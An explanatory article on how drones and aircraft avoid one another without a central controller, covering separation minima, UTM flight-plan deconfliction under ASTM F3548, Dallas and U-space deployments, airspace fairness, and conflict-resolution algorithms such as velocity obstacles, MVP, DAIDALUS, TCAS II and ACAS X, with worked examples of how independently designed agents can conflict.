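# How autonomous aircraft and drones avoid each other without a central controller, and what that teaches about the safety of many AI agents

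## What is the problem when no controller separates the aircraft?

Aircraft separation means keeping aircraft far enough apart that they do not collide. People still do most of it. A pilot looks out of the window and steers clear of other traffic, or an air traffic controller watches a screen and tells each pilot what to do. Drones fit badly into both arrangements. No one is on board to look out, and some operators want a few remote pilots to supervise a larger number of aircraft, so no flight would have its own pilot. Controllers are also already at capacity in some areas, according to *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA paper by Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025).

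Without a controller, each aircraft must decide for itself how to keep clear of the others. The aircraft come from different makers, each with its own software, and no single designer sees all of it.

### How close is too close

Aviation uses several distances, and the largest is about sixty times the smallest. The largest are the separation minima, which the *ATM Operational Concept Document* of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, defines as the smallest displacements that keep the risk of collision at an acceptable level. For airliners en route, they are usually 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) horizontally and 1,000 ft (305 m) vertically.

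The minimum separation depends on altitude and equipment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has its en-route controllers keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart below about 60,000 ft and 10 miles apart above it. At lower levels, they may reduce this to 3 miles where radar coverage is good enough, according to FAA's *Radar Separation*. The vertical minimum in FAA's *Altitude Assignment and Verification* is 1,000 ft up to about 41,000 ft and generally 2,000 ft above that. These buffers are this large partly because radar limits how precisely controllers can locate aircraft.

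A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance both horizontally and vertically. *Loss of Separation*, on the reference site SKYbrary, explains that both minimums must be broken at once: two airliners 2 miles apart are properly separated if one is 1,000 ft above the other. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. If two airliners at the same height will pass 3 miles apart in five minutes unless one of them turns, they are in conflict now, though they may still be 80 miles apart. Some papers use the word differently. *Inventory of Decentralized Conflict Detection and Resolution Systems in Air Traffic* (Dimarogonas and Kyriakopoulos, 2003) calls the actual loss of separation a "conflict" and the prediction a "potential conflict".

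A near mid-air collision, or NMAC, is much closer to disaster. For crewed aircraft it means coming within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically, a definition that SKYbrary's *NMAC* (2022) traces to the technical standard for airliners' collision avoidance equipment. Engineers use NMACs as a stand-in for real collisions, which are too rare to count. For incident reports, the FAA uses the term more loosely, counting a possibility of collision from passing within 500 ft of another aircraft.

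These figures are far too large for two small delivery drones. The May 2025 specification from the standards body ASTM for drones that detect and avoid other traffic therefore uses smaller figures to define an NMAC between drones. It leaves for future work how rare these events must be.

A buffer called "well clear" lies between the separation minimum and the NMAC. The rules of the air require pilots to stay well clear of other aircraft, and for most of aviation's history pilots judged for themselves what that meant. Software cannot apply a standard that depends on a pilot's judgement. DO-365, the US standard for drone detect-and-avoid equipment, replaces that judgement with a specified threshold, as Rorie, Monk and colleagues describe. In such standards, well clear is a boundary in distance and time, so a fast-closing aircraft can breach it from further away than a slow one.

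### Three layers of protection

ICAO divides collision prevention into three layers. The first is strategic deconfliction, in which planners remove overlaps between flight plans, mostly before take-off, so that fewer aircraft meet. The second is tactical deconfliction, which ICAO calls separation provision. A person or system detects a conflict from the aircraft's positions and predicted paths, works out a change of speed, heading or height, carries it out, and checks that it works. The third is collision avoidance, the last resort when separation has failed and a collision is seconds away. For this purpose, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives the pilot an instruction, or advisory, such as "climb", without waiting for a controller.

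Under ICAO's rules, designers may not count collision avoidance, the last layer, when they calculate the safety of the layer above it, tactical deconfliction. Tactical deconfliction therefore has to be safe enough on its own. The two layers must still be compatible, even though they work independently.

The strategic layer could separate aircraft almost entirely on its own if every flight had a large private block of sky. Wing and colleagues accept that this could be safe, but it wastes airspace, and wastes more as traffic grows. The tactical layer exists largely so that aircraft can use the same airspace efficiently.

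For drones, engineers are building the strategic and short-range layers first. UAS traffic management (UTM), a system of networked services through which operators share their plans, handles the strategic layer. At short range, detect-and-avoid systems sense nearby traffic and steer away from it. Wing and colleagues find a gap between the two. A controller who turns an airliner usually considers where both aircraft are going and how each will get back on its way. Current detect-and-avoid systems use the other aircraft's present position and motion, with no information about its intended route, and their guidance is essentially a heading to fly. In July 2025, when Wing and colleagues wrote, no flight rules authorised aircraft to separate themselves automatically without a human as the backup.

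### Who decides, and who broadcasts

Under centralised control, one party makes the decisions for every aircraft in a region. For example, a controller is responsible for all the flights under instrument rules in a sector, and each flies by that controller's clearance. Under decentralised control, each aircraft or its operator decides for itself. This is an old arrangement, since pilots flying under visual rules have always shared responsibility for avoiding one another. Wing and colleagues observe that neither arrangement has ever come with a figure for the remaining collision risk, and that the aviation community accepts this. The community is unlikely to accept software without such a figure.

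Dimarogonas and Kyriakopoulos grade decentralisation by how much each aircraft knows about the actions and aims of the others. In the most decentralised case, an aircraft knows neither and plans for the worst the others could do. They also review a less decentralised scheme, in which each aircraft knows the position and destination of every other aircraft within a set radius and plans a path that suits the whole group. If the radius is large enough, the scheme becomes centralised. In simulations, the decentralised version burned more fuel than the centralised one but coped better with faults.

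The idea of handing these decisions to the aircraft dates from the "free flight" proposals of the 1990s. From 1994, airlines pressed for freedom from fixed airways and from having to ask permission for every change of route. The advisory body RTCA published a plan in its *Task Force 3 Final Report on Free Flight Implementation* (1995). Operators would have the "freedom to select their path and speed in real-time", and controllers would restrict them only for reasons such as separation or airport capacity. Satellite navigation made the plan plausible because an aircraft could now determine and broadcast its own position more precisely than radar could measure it. The motive was chiefly economic, as the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) shows, and planners still expected controllers to step in when pilots could not resolve a conflict. Researchers have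 since applied the idea to drones. *Conflict Detection, Resolution, and Collision Avoidance for Decentralized UAV Autonomy* (D'Apolito, Fanta-Jende and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for doing so: the number of operators at low altitude may far exceed anything in conventional aviation.

An aircraft can avoid other traffic only if it can detect it. Cooperative traffic announces itself by radio, mainly through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). An aircraft with ADS-B gets its position from satellite navigation and continually broadcasts it with its ground speed, track and rate of climb. Remote ID is a short-range radio broadcast of a drone's identity and position and the location of its operator or take-off point. To detect non-cooperative traffic, such as an old light aircraft with no transmitter, a drone needs radar, cameras or other sensors. D'Apolito and colleagues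 found that none of these sensors alone gives accurate and continuous information about all the traffic.

The FAA's proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, would presume that a drone has right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft broadcasts by ADS-B or an approved substitute. There are other exceptions, such as near airports. The drones themselves could not transmit by ADS-B, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), so a pilot without the equipment would have to yield to a drone that isn't transmitting by ADS-B either. The final rule is due by 7 December 2026 and was still under federal review on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

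*Transforming Aviation* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that existing technology does not allow two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. In "cooperative" traffic, they can announce where they are, but they cannot agree on who goes which way.

### Two drones head-on

Suppose drone A flies north and drone B flies south, straight at each other, each at 15 m/s. They are 1,000 m apart and need 50 m of separation. They close at 30 m/s, so they would meet in 1,000 / 30 ≈ 33 s.

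Suppose each drone can add a sideways motion of 1.5 m/s while keeping its forward speed. Over 33 s that comes to 50 m. Call the sideways speeds *a* and *b*, counting east as positive for both drones. When the drones draw level, the gap between them is

gap = |*a* − *b*| × 33.3 s.

A's right is east, so moving right makes *a* = +1.5. B faces the other way, so its right is west and moving right makes *b* = −1.5. If both move to their own right, the difference is 3 m/s and they pass 100 m apart. If A moves right and B moves left, both drift east at the same speed, so no sideways gap opens between them and they collide.

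| Gap when the drones draw level | B holds course | B moves to its right | B moves to its left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds course | 0 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| A moves to its right | 50 m | 100 m | 0 m |
| A moves to its left | 50 m | 0 m | 100 m |

The obvious way for A's designer to test the software is to fly it at a drone that holds its course. In that test, moving right and moving left both leave 50 m of separation, which is just enough. If B's designer runs the same test and gets the same result, one company may ship "right" and the other "left", each with test results showing that its product works. The collision appears only in a cell of the table that neither designer tested, and neither could have known to test it without seeing the other's code. This is a multi-agent safety problem because each manoeuvre is sensible by itself, but the outcome depends on the combination. A controller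 would not face this problem, since one person would choose both manoeuvres.

Free flight caused a milder version of the same problem with real airliners. When the FAA let more flights file their own preferred routes, several sometimes requested the same one, though each request was reasonable on its own. The National Research Council recounts that these aircraft bunched up and slowed down, and controllers sent some of them back to the route they had wanted to avoid.

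Two drones can still collide even if they watch each other more closely. Suppose both have drifted east for 10 s and detect that the gap is not opening. If only one reverses, the remaining 23 s are enough to open a gap of 70 m, but if both reverse, they drift west together and still collide. People do the same in corridors, where it is harmless. An ADS-B message would not prevent this, because it reports the other drone's current motion but not the rule that drone will use to choose its next move.

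A cautious designer might therefore plan for the worst case. If B can move sideways at up to 1.5 m/s in either direction, A can be sure of its 50 m only by moving at 3 m/s. But B's designer, reasoning the same way, wants B to be 1.5 m/s faster than A, and they cannot both have the faster drone. Acting earlier reduces the extra speed each drone needs, but never to zero. If the drones are equally capable, their designers therefore have to assume something about how the other drone will behave.

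That assumption traditionally comes from a rule of the road. Aviation's rule for this case is to turn right, which resolves the conflict in the example if both drones follow it. There are also proofs that two separately written programs can be made compatible if both meet certain shared criteria. In 1998, the National Research Council doubted that the existing rules of the road would be enough for free flight. They may not settle, for example, whether a small, agile aircraft should manoeuvre more than a large one, or when a pilot should climb instead of turning.

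Even the right-turn rule can fail when the two tracks are slightly offset. Suppose B's track is 20 m east of A's. A's designer follows the rule, so A moves 70 m to its right, crossing B's track to pass 50 m beyond it. B's designer prefers the smallest detour, so B moves 30 m to its left, which is also east. Either manoeuvre would leave 50 m between the drones if the other drone held its course, but together they leave only 20 m.

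## How are drone flights kept apart before take-off?

The surest way to stop two drones from dodging into each other is to plan their flights so that they never meet. UTM does this without a controller. Each operator plans through a service provider, which may be an outside company or the operator's own software, and several providers serve the same airspace. They exchange plans under a common standard known as F3548, ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). For each flight, the provider:

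1. describes the flight as blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time;
2. finds the other plans nearby, including those of other providers;
3. changes its own plan if they overlap;
4. publishes the result;
5. checks during the flight that the drone stays inside its blocks, and warns the others if it does not.

### Booking a volume of airspace

F3548 calls each block a "4D volume", meaning a region of airspace plus a start and end time. Under the standard, two plans conflict if a volume in one shares even one point with a volume in the other at the same moment. Drones with conflicting plans might still never come near each other.

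The size of a volume depends on how accurately the drone flies. ASTM's example combines three errors: the planned path may be slightly wrong, the drone may stray from it, and the drone's estimate of its own position may be off. The volume also needs a margin in time to allow for wind and late departures. The drone only has to stay inside the volume for a specified percentage of the flight.

Smaller volumes leave more room for other flights. A 3 km flight at 15 m/s takes 200 s. If the operator books the whole route as one volume, with a margin of 10 s at each end, nobody else can use any of it for 220 s. Splitting the route into six 500 m volumes with the same margins reduces the booking for each to about 53 s.

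When operators share volumes of airspace, only the provider that draws them needs to know how the drone flies, so the standard can handle aircraft whose designs other companies cannot see. If operators shared routes instead, every provider would need a detailed model of every other company's aircraft to work out how much room each drone needs.

### Finding the other plans

Providers find one another's plans through a shared register, the discovery and synchronisation service (DSS). InterUSS, an open-source project hosted by the Linux Foundation, develops one version of it. According to InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, the DSS lists roughly where each plan is and which provider to contact. It does not store flight details, so providers get the exact volumes from one another. Because the DSS records locations coarsely, a search finds every real overlap but sometimes also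 returns plans that are only close.

UTM has a central record but no central controller. Several organisations can each host a copy of the record, partly because the companies involved did not want to "pick a winner" to run it, according to Rios (2024) in the NASA paper *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*. The copies share one database, which is designed to give a provider the same answer through any copy. Rios is wary of linking separate registers, and compares it to two prisoners in different cells playing chess by calling out their moves, each with their own board. InterUSS is testing how the DSS performs under heavier loads and exploring a different way for the copies to agree, according to Unmanned Airspace's *InterUSS focus group turns its attention to DSS performance and scalability*.

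### Two plans filed a second apart

A provider that searches the register can still miss a plan that another provider files just after the search. F3548 therefore gives every plan a version number, which changes whenever the provider changes the plan. To file a normal plan, a provider must send the DSS the current version numbers of all the other plans nearby. The Linux Foundation describes this as making providers prove that they are aware of the other flights.

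Suppose providers P and Q both want to fly over the same car park at 10:20. One other flight, with version number a1, is already on record nearby. (Real version numbers are much longer.)

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | P and Q both search the area, find the existing flight and plan around it. Neither has filed yet, so neither can see the other's plan. |
| 10:00:05 | P files its plan with a1. The list is complete, so the DSS accepts the plan, which gets version number b1. |
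| 10:00:06 | Q files its plan with a1. The list now lacks b1, so the DSS rejects the plan and tells Q about P's. |
| 10:00:07 | Q gets P's volumes and b1 from P, finds the overlap and delays its own take-off by three minutes. |
| 10:00:08 | Q files again with a1 and b1, and the DSS accepts the plan. |

If both plans had reached different copies of the DSS at the same instant, the shared database would still have put one first. If P had changed its plan while Q was replanning, b1 would have been out of date and Q would have had to ask again. Database engineers call this optimistic concurrency control. Nobody locks the airspace while planning, but the DSS rejects any plan based on old information.

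The DSS cannot check that the plans are actually separate, because it does not have the exact volumes. In a test run published by InterUSS, it correctly rejected plans that lacked a version number, but it accepted a plan that overlapped two others once the provider had supplied both of their version numbers. Some countries may allow such overlaps, for example between hobby flights whose pilots can see each other's drones. Where the rules forbid them, Q's own software has to compare the volumes and hold back the plan. If that software has a bug, Q can still double-book the car park, even though it will have been told about P's flight. InterUSS therefore tests the providers' software too, for example by trying to plan one flight across another of equal priority.

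### What the bookings guarantee

F3548 does not specify how Q should find a new plan. ASTM left this out so that companies could innovate. Q could use a simple search, a neural network or a person with a map. Whatever planning software their operators use, two participating drones will not collide as long as the providers refuse forbidden overlaps, the DSS copies agree, and both drones stay inside their volumes. Neither of the two head-on drones would need to guess which way the other will turn, because they would never have bookings for the same place at the same time.

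Two volumes may lie almost side by side, so no minimum distance between flights is guaranteed. The safety margin is whatever each provider has built into its own volumes.

The guarantee also covers only drones that take part in the system, and F3548 deals with crewed aircraft only when someone has marked off airspace for them in advance. ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions about 100 to 1,000 times less likely, but this depends heavily on how many drones take part and how often they stray. If 90% take part and any two drones are equally likely to meet, both are participants in only 81% of meetings. Even perfect coordination would then leave 19% of the risk, about a fivefold reduction. A hundredfold reduction would need about 99.5% participation.

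### When a drone leaves its volume

When a drone leaves its volume, its provider marks the flight as "nonconforming" and adds new volumes that cover where the drone may go, even if they overlap other flights. It notifies the providers of nearby flights, which can request the drone's current position if it is available. If the drone does not recover within a set time, the flight's status changes to "contingent" and cannot return to normal. If the operator has lost control, the provider can only mark out everywhere the drone could still reach. The other operators decide for themselves whether to replan or manoeuvre. By then the tactical layer has to keep the drones apart, because the plans no longer do.

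The warning is only as reliable as the position data, which usually come from the drone itself. If the drone's navigation is 100 m out, it may appear to be inside its volume when it isn't. A lost link is easier to notice, because the provider must treat a drone as nonconforming if it sends no data for too long. But the provider still won't know where the drone is, and F3548 does not cover places without a lasting connection.

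Providers can also fail. If P's server goes down, Q cannot get P's volumes. If Q stays out of the area, one broken server could block a neighbourhood, so someone has to decide when a provider counts as unavailable. FAA's *UFT Final Report* on a field test found that this part of the standard needed more work. It found the same for the long-term check on how often each operator's drones stay inside their volumes. That check matters because an operator whose drones often stray may be booking volumes that are too small.

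### The evidence from Dallas

In July 2024, the FAA authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas using UTM. (Wing is Alphabet's drone company and is unrelated to the NASA researcher of that name.) The scheme began with five companies and grew to more than twelve in under a year, according to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, a summary of a Virginia Tech report on the rollout. The FAA has approved providers one at a time while its Part 108 and Part 146 rules are still proposals.

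The most detailed figures come from Wing and another delivery company, Flytrex, as reported in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026). In January and February 2026, the two companies made about 8,000 delivery flights in two areas they shared. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, for more than ten hours a day, and reported no airspace conflicts. At one site, Wing's base was 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations.

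This shows that rival companies can run the system every day, but it is weak evidence about safety. Traffic was light, at roughly a dozen flights an hour at each site. The companies did not report how many plans overlapped when first filed or how often drones left their volumes, so it is hard to tell how many conflicts UTM prevented. Even with no conflicts in 8,000 flights, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the more than 200,000 deliveries Flytrex has made would have included about 75 conflicts.

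It is also unclear how automatic the system is. Flytrex says that the software adjusts flight paths without manual coordination between the companies. But CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA by a nonprofit research organisation, says that operators in Dallas resolved conflicts by hand, case by case. CNA may have been describing an earlier stage, since Flytrex and Wing only began coordinating in May 2025.

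### U-space in Europe

The European Union's version of UTM is called U-space. Since January 2023, an EU regulation has required four services wherever a country designates U-space airspace. Providers must share the identity and position of drones in flight, tell operators about restricted zones, authorise flights, and supply information about other traffic. To authorise a flight, they check its plan against the others, much as in Dallas. Flights such as police and rescue missions get priority, and the rest are first come, first served. The traffic service goes beyond F3548 by telling operators about other aircraft nearby even when every drone is following its plan.

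EU guidance lists F3548 as a possible way to comply, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*. But countries have been slow to adopt U-space. In July 2025, Unmanned Airspace called this a "logjam" that was starting to harm the European drone industry.

### Who gets the airspace first

In the example, Q had to delay its flight because it filed one second later. Where overlaps are forbidden and two flights have equal priority, F3548 favours whichever was planned first. It has no rules on fairness, though it requires providers to log data that could inform such rules later.

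First come, first served favours businesses that know their flights well in advance. A parcel company can plan hours ahead, while a restaurant gets its orders minutes before the food has to leave. Booking early also costs nothing under F3548, so an operator could gain by reserving more airspace than it needs.

CNA compared this rule with a lottery, using 20 planned flights in Alaska in July 2025, five of them simulated. The lottery software collected the plans for each hour and scheduled them in random order shortly before the hour began. Under both rules, urgent flights such as search and rescue had priority over routine ones, and some airspace was temporarily closed. CNA also tested the effect of operators splitting some of the longer flights into three volumes.

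| Rule | Average delay to take-off | Average time from filing to final schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First come, unsplit flights | 24.0 min | 11.8 min |
| Lottery, unsplit flights | 15.0 min | 36.4 min |
| First come, split flights | 13.8 min | 8.8 min |
| Lottery, split flights | 13.8 min | 38.8 min |

The lottery reduced delays only when flights were not split, and a single flight that left 130 minutes late accounts for much of that difference. Splitting the flights worked just as well, and operators got answers sooner. CNA ran each case only once, so small differences mean little.

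This lottery doesn't help the restaurant much either. A plan filed in the same hour as its take-off is automatically moved to the next hour. If the restaurant files 15 minutes ahead, its plan will be moved about three times in four.

Auctions and quotas are other possible answers, though F3548 provides for neither. Economists have long proposed auctions for take-off and landing slots at crowded airports. A drone auction would let the restaurant outbid the parcel company, but it would favour whoever could pay most, and for on-demand flights someone would have to run it within seconds. A quota would stop one large company from taking all the airspace over a suburb, but airspace would go unused whenever a company did not need its share, and someone would have to decide how much to give newcomers.

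Wing (2020) wrote that later versions of the ASTM standard would cover priority flights and negotiation between providers. ASTM is now working on a revision that covers both, along with fairness and pre-emption, which lets an urgent flight displace one that is already booked.

Most of these changes would have little effect on safety, because whichever provider goes first, the other still has to know about the flight and plan around it. Pre-emption is an exception, because it lets a high-priority plan overlap a low-priority one, even if the low-priority drone is already in the air. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the drone company DroneUp, says US providers had to adopt rules allowing this by 6 March 2026, after the period covered by the Dallas figures. DroneUp planned to notify the low-priority drone's operator and leave the decision to its pilot. Until someone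 changes the plan, only the pilot or the drone's own avoidance software keeps the two aircraft apart.

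## How does an aircraft choose an evasive manoeuvre?

When flight plans no longer keep two aircraft apart, the software on board has between a few seconds and a few minutes to pick a manoeuvre. Engineers build this software in two main ways. Geometric methods calculate a change of course during the flight from the aircraft's current positions and velocities. With optimisation methods, a computer works out in advance the best response to every situation in a model of how aircraft meet, and the aircraft looks up the response during the flight. Both approaches need an assumption about how the other aircraft will move.

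### The closest approach

Geometric methods usually assume that both aircraft will hold their present velocity. Let *s* be the intruder's position relative to the ownship, and *v* its velocity relative to the ownship. After *t* seconds the intruder will be at *s* + *vt*, so the square of the distance between them will be

|*s* + *vt*|² = *s*·*s* + 2*t*(*s*·*v*) + *t*²(*v*·*v*).

(The dot means multiplying the matching components of two vectors and adding the results.) The distance is smallest when the rate of change of this expression is zero, so 2(*s*·*v*) + 2*t*(*v*·*v*) = 0, which gives

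*t* = −(*s*·*v*) / (*v*·*v*).

A negative answer means that the aircraft are already moving apart.

The two drones each fly at 15 m/s towards each other from 1,000 m apart, with B's track 20 m east of A's. B's position relative to A, in metres east and north, is *s* = (20, 1,000), and its relative velocity is *v* = (0, −30) m/s. Then *s*·*v* = −30,000 and *v*·*v* = 900, so the closest approach comes after 30,000/900 = 33.3 s. B will then be at (20, 0), which is 20 m from A. The drones need 50 m of separation, so they are in conflict.

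The software also needs a look-ahead time, beyond which it ignores conflicts. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2020), in *Review of Conflict Resolution Methods for Manned and Unmanned Aviation*, used five minutes. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, used 90 seconds for simulated air taxis. Looking further ahead allows gentler manoeuvres but produces more false alarms, because aircraft may turn before the predicted conflict. A straight-line prediction also misses conflicts that a planned turn will cause. Aircraft could broadcast their planned turns, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe a simpler rule that no aircraft may turn into a new conflict, which reduces the need for broadcasts.

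### Velocity obstacles

To find a way out of the conflict, treat the intruder as stationary and draw a circle around it with a radius equal to the required separation, *R*. The ownship then approaches at the relative velocity −*v*. It will enter the circle if this velocity points between the two lines from the ownship that just touch the circle. These lines form a cone, whose half-angle is

arcsin(*R* / *d*),

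where *d* is the current distance between the aircraft. The cone contains every relative velocity that leads to a conflict. Adding the intruder's own velocity to each of them gives the velocities that the ownship must avoid, which engineers call a velocity obstacle.

For the two drones, the cone's half-angle is arcsin(50 / 1,000) ≈ 2.9°. The direction from A to B is 1.1° east of north, and A approaches B due north, so A is inside the cone. The nearer edge is 1.7° to the west. The smallest change of velocity that takes A to that edge is 30 × sin 1.7° ≈ 0.9 m/s to the left. Over 33 s this moves A by 30 m, which widens the gap from 20 m to 50 m. If A waited until the drones were 200 m apart, the half-angle would be about 14° and A would need to change its velocity by 4.5 m/s.

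If B's software makes the same calculation, B also moves to its own left, which is east, and the drones pass 80 m apart. Ribeiro and colleagues call this the "shortest way out" and note that it gives two aircraft compatible manoeuvres without negotiation, because the geometry is the same for both. But both designers have to use this method. In the earlier example with this offset, only B's designer did, and the drones passed 20 m apart. The method also needs a tie-break when the drones are exactly head-on, since left and right are then equally short.

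### Pushing the aircraft apart

Potential-field methods treat aircraft like electric charges that repel each other. The modified voltage potential method (MVP) applies this push to the positions that the aircraft are predicted to have at their closest approach. If the predicted miss distance is *m*, the ownship has to add *R* − *m* in the *t* seconds that remain, so it changes its velocity by about

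(*R* − *m*) / *t*.

For drone A this is (50 − 20) / 33.3 = 0.9 m/s, almost the same as the shortest way out. The full formula includes a correction that stops the aircraft from clipping the edge of the circle. The correction makes almost no difference at 1,000 m but matters more at short range.

The two methods differ more when the position data are wrong. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, simulated drones with realistic errors in their broadcast positions and velocities. MVP prevented more losses of separation and kept the drones farther apart, especially when they were closing slowly. MVP keeps pushing the aircraft outwards, while the shortest way out can reverse direction partway through. The errors also mean that if the drones are due to lose separation exactly at the end of the look-ahead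 time, the software has less than a 50% chance of detecting the conflict on that check, although it checks again as they get closer. Such errors matter more for drones than for airliners, because drones may be only 50 to 200 m apart.

MVP's manoeuvres usually use little extra energy. Zongo and Wei simulated 10 to 60 air taxis at a time in a circle of 10 nautical miles' radius, and analysed about 72,000 flight segments. The median flight used less than 1.5% extra energy at every traffic level, but the worst case at the highest density was 44%. They had not checked their energy model against flight-test measurements, and it covered only cruising flight.

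### The Delft comparison

Ribeiro and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, reviewed more than a hundred methods and found that the published results were hard to compare, because researchers had used different simulators, traffic and measures. They therefore ran four methods in the same open-source simulator, BlueSky:

- **MVP:** each aircraft adds up the pushes from all the intruders it is in conflict with.
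- **Solution space:** each aircraft takes all the velocities it can fly, removes every velocity obstacle, and picks the nearest velocity that is left.
- **Negotiation:** aircraft in conflict broadcast their intended manoeuvres to one another and revise them, for up to five rounds.
- **Central planner:** a single program redirects the aircraft one by one, choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest combined cost in extra distance, change of speed and closeness to others.

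One set of simulations had 648 to 911 Boeing 747s in the air at once, which had to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. The other had 1,080 to 1,440 small DJI quadcopters at once, which had to stay at least 50 m apart. All the aircraft in a simulation cruised at the same height and could change only heading and speed. The software checked for conflicts every second, and there was no wind.

| Method | Number of conflicts | Losses of separation |
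|---|---|---|
| MVP | Second fewest | Fewest |
| Solution space | Fewest | Most |
| Negotiation | Most | Few, with better results for airliners than for drones |
| Central planner | Nearly as many as negotiation | More for airliners; about as few as MVP for drones |

All four methods greatly reduced losses of separation compared with doing nothing. MVP added the least distance and time to flights. The solution-space method had the fewest conflicts but lost separation most often, probably because dense traffic sometimes left no velocity that would avoid every intruder. In those cases the aircraft did nothing, whereas MVP always produces some manoeuvre, even if it does not solve every conflict at once.

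This is good evidence that a simple geometric rule can match or beat more elaborate methods, but it is not a final ranking. Hoekstra had helped to develop MVP. The central planner's results depended heavily on its cost weights, which were the same for airliners and drones. The highest drone density tested was 16,000 per 10,000 square nautical miles, less than 2% of one forecast for parcel drones over Paris in 2035. Most importantly, every aircraft in a simulation used the same method, so the results don't show what happens when a drone using MVP meets one that is programmed to negotiate.

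### DAIDALUS and its bands

MVP and the shortest way out each produce a single new velocity, but a remote pilot may prefer to see which options are safe. NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) shows this as "bands", ranges of heading, ground speed, climb rate and height. According to NASA's documentation, DAIDALUS can also recommend a particular direction, and it is a reference implementation of the US detect-and-avoid standard DO-365.

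DAIDALUS aims to keep the drone well clear of other traffic. Muñoz (2015), in *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems*, gives the exact rule, with thresholds that a research panel had proposed. Two aircraft are no longer well clear when both of these conditions hold:

- Horizontally, they are less than 4,000 ft (1,219 m) apart, or they are on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other and their "modified tau" is below 35 s.
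- Vertically, they are less than 450 ft (137 m) apart.

Modified tau is a rough measure of the time left. For an aircraft at range *r* closing at speed *c*, it equals (*r*² − *D*²) / (*rc*), where *D* is the 4,000 ft threshold. An aircraft approaching head-on at 100 m/s breaches well clear from about 3.9 km away, and one approaching at 30 m/s from about 1.9 km. These thresholds are too large for the two delivery drones, which would have breached them before the example began.

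Muñoz's group at NASA proved several properties of the rule with a computer proof assistant. One is symmetry, which means that two aircraft with the same data always agree on whether they are well clear. Another is that two aircraft flying straight can lose well clear only once, so the warning cannot switch off and on again during a single pass. The panel required these properties, which helped it rule out two of the three definitions it was considering.

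A band works like a slice through a velocity obstacle. If drone A keeps its speed of 15 m/s and changes only its heading, the heading band with the simple 50 m circle runs from 3.4° left to 8.0° right of north, because every heading in that range leads to a conflict. The speed band covers every forward speed, because A will still pass 20 m from B whether it speeds up or slows down. DAIDALUS does the same kind of calculation with the well-clear rule, and can allow for the time the drone takes to turn or climb.

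If the drone's current course is outside the bands, they show the pilot which changes to avoid. If the current course is inside a band, the pilot has to leave it. When the drone can no longer avoid a breach of well clear, DAIDALUS displays recovery bands, which contain the manoeuvres that would regain it.

This method assumes that the other aircraft hold their course. If an intruder turns, the bands change only at the next update. The FAA's latest approval standard for detect-and-avoid equipment took effect on 26 February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace, and adopts a newer version of DO-365.

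### The hand-written rules of TCAS II

Collision avoidance systems have less time and give more specific instructions. TCAS II, the version of TCAS that large airliners carry, tells pilots to climb or descend but never to turn. Airliners manoeuvre better vertically, and a climb or descent keeps them on their horizontal route. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its logic in simplified form:

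1. Project both aircraft forward in a straight line. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both below set thresholds, issue a warning or an advisory.
2. If an advisory is needed, project a standard climb and a standard descent. Each assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. Choose whichever direction leaves the greater vertical gap.
3. Project the advisories available in that direction, and choose the weakest one that gives the required gap.

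Suppose the two aircraft will be closest in 25 s, the intruder is flying level at the same height, and the required gap is 400 ft. After the five-second delay, 20 s remain. Descending at 1,500 ft/min would create a gap of about 500 ft, ignoring the time it takes to reach that rate, so TCAS II would not instruct the pilot to descend at 2,500 ft/min.

The real system has many more rules, such as when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. Engineers added and adjusted these rules over many years, and the reasons for some have been lost, according to a report by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2010). Katz and colleagues explain that even a small change can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS II produced more unnecessary alerts as traffic grew, and its engineers found it hard to reduce them without weakening safety.

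### How ACAS X scores its options

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) replaces most of these rules with a table of scores. Its designers first describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next situation with known probabilities. The model has four parts:

- **States:** for vertical advisories, these combine the height difference, each aircraft's climb rate, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
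- **Actions:** these are the possible advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16, plus "clear of conflict".
- **Probabilities:** the intruder accelerates at random, with no preference for up or down, and the pilot's response time also varies.
- **Costs:** an NMAC is very expensive. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory costs a little.

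Reducing the horizontal situation to one number, the time left until the aircraft meet, keeps the table small enough to compute. A computer works backwards from that meeting, using dynamic programming, to calculate the expected penalty for every action in every state. The aircraft carries the resulting table.

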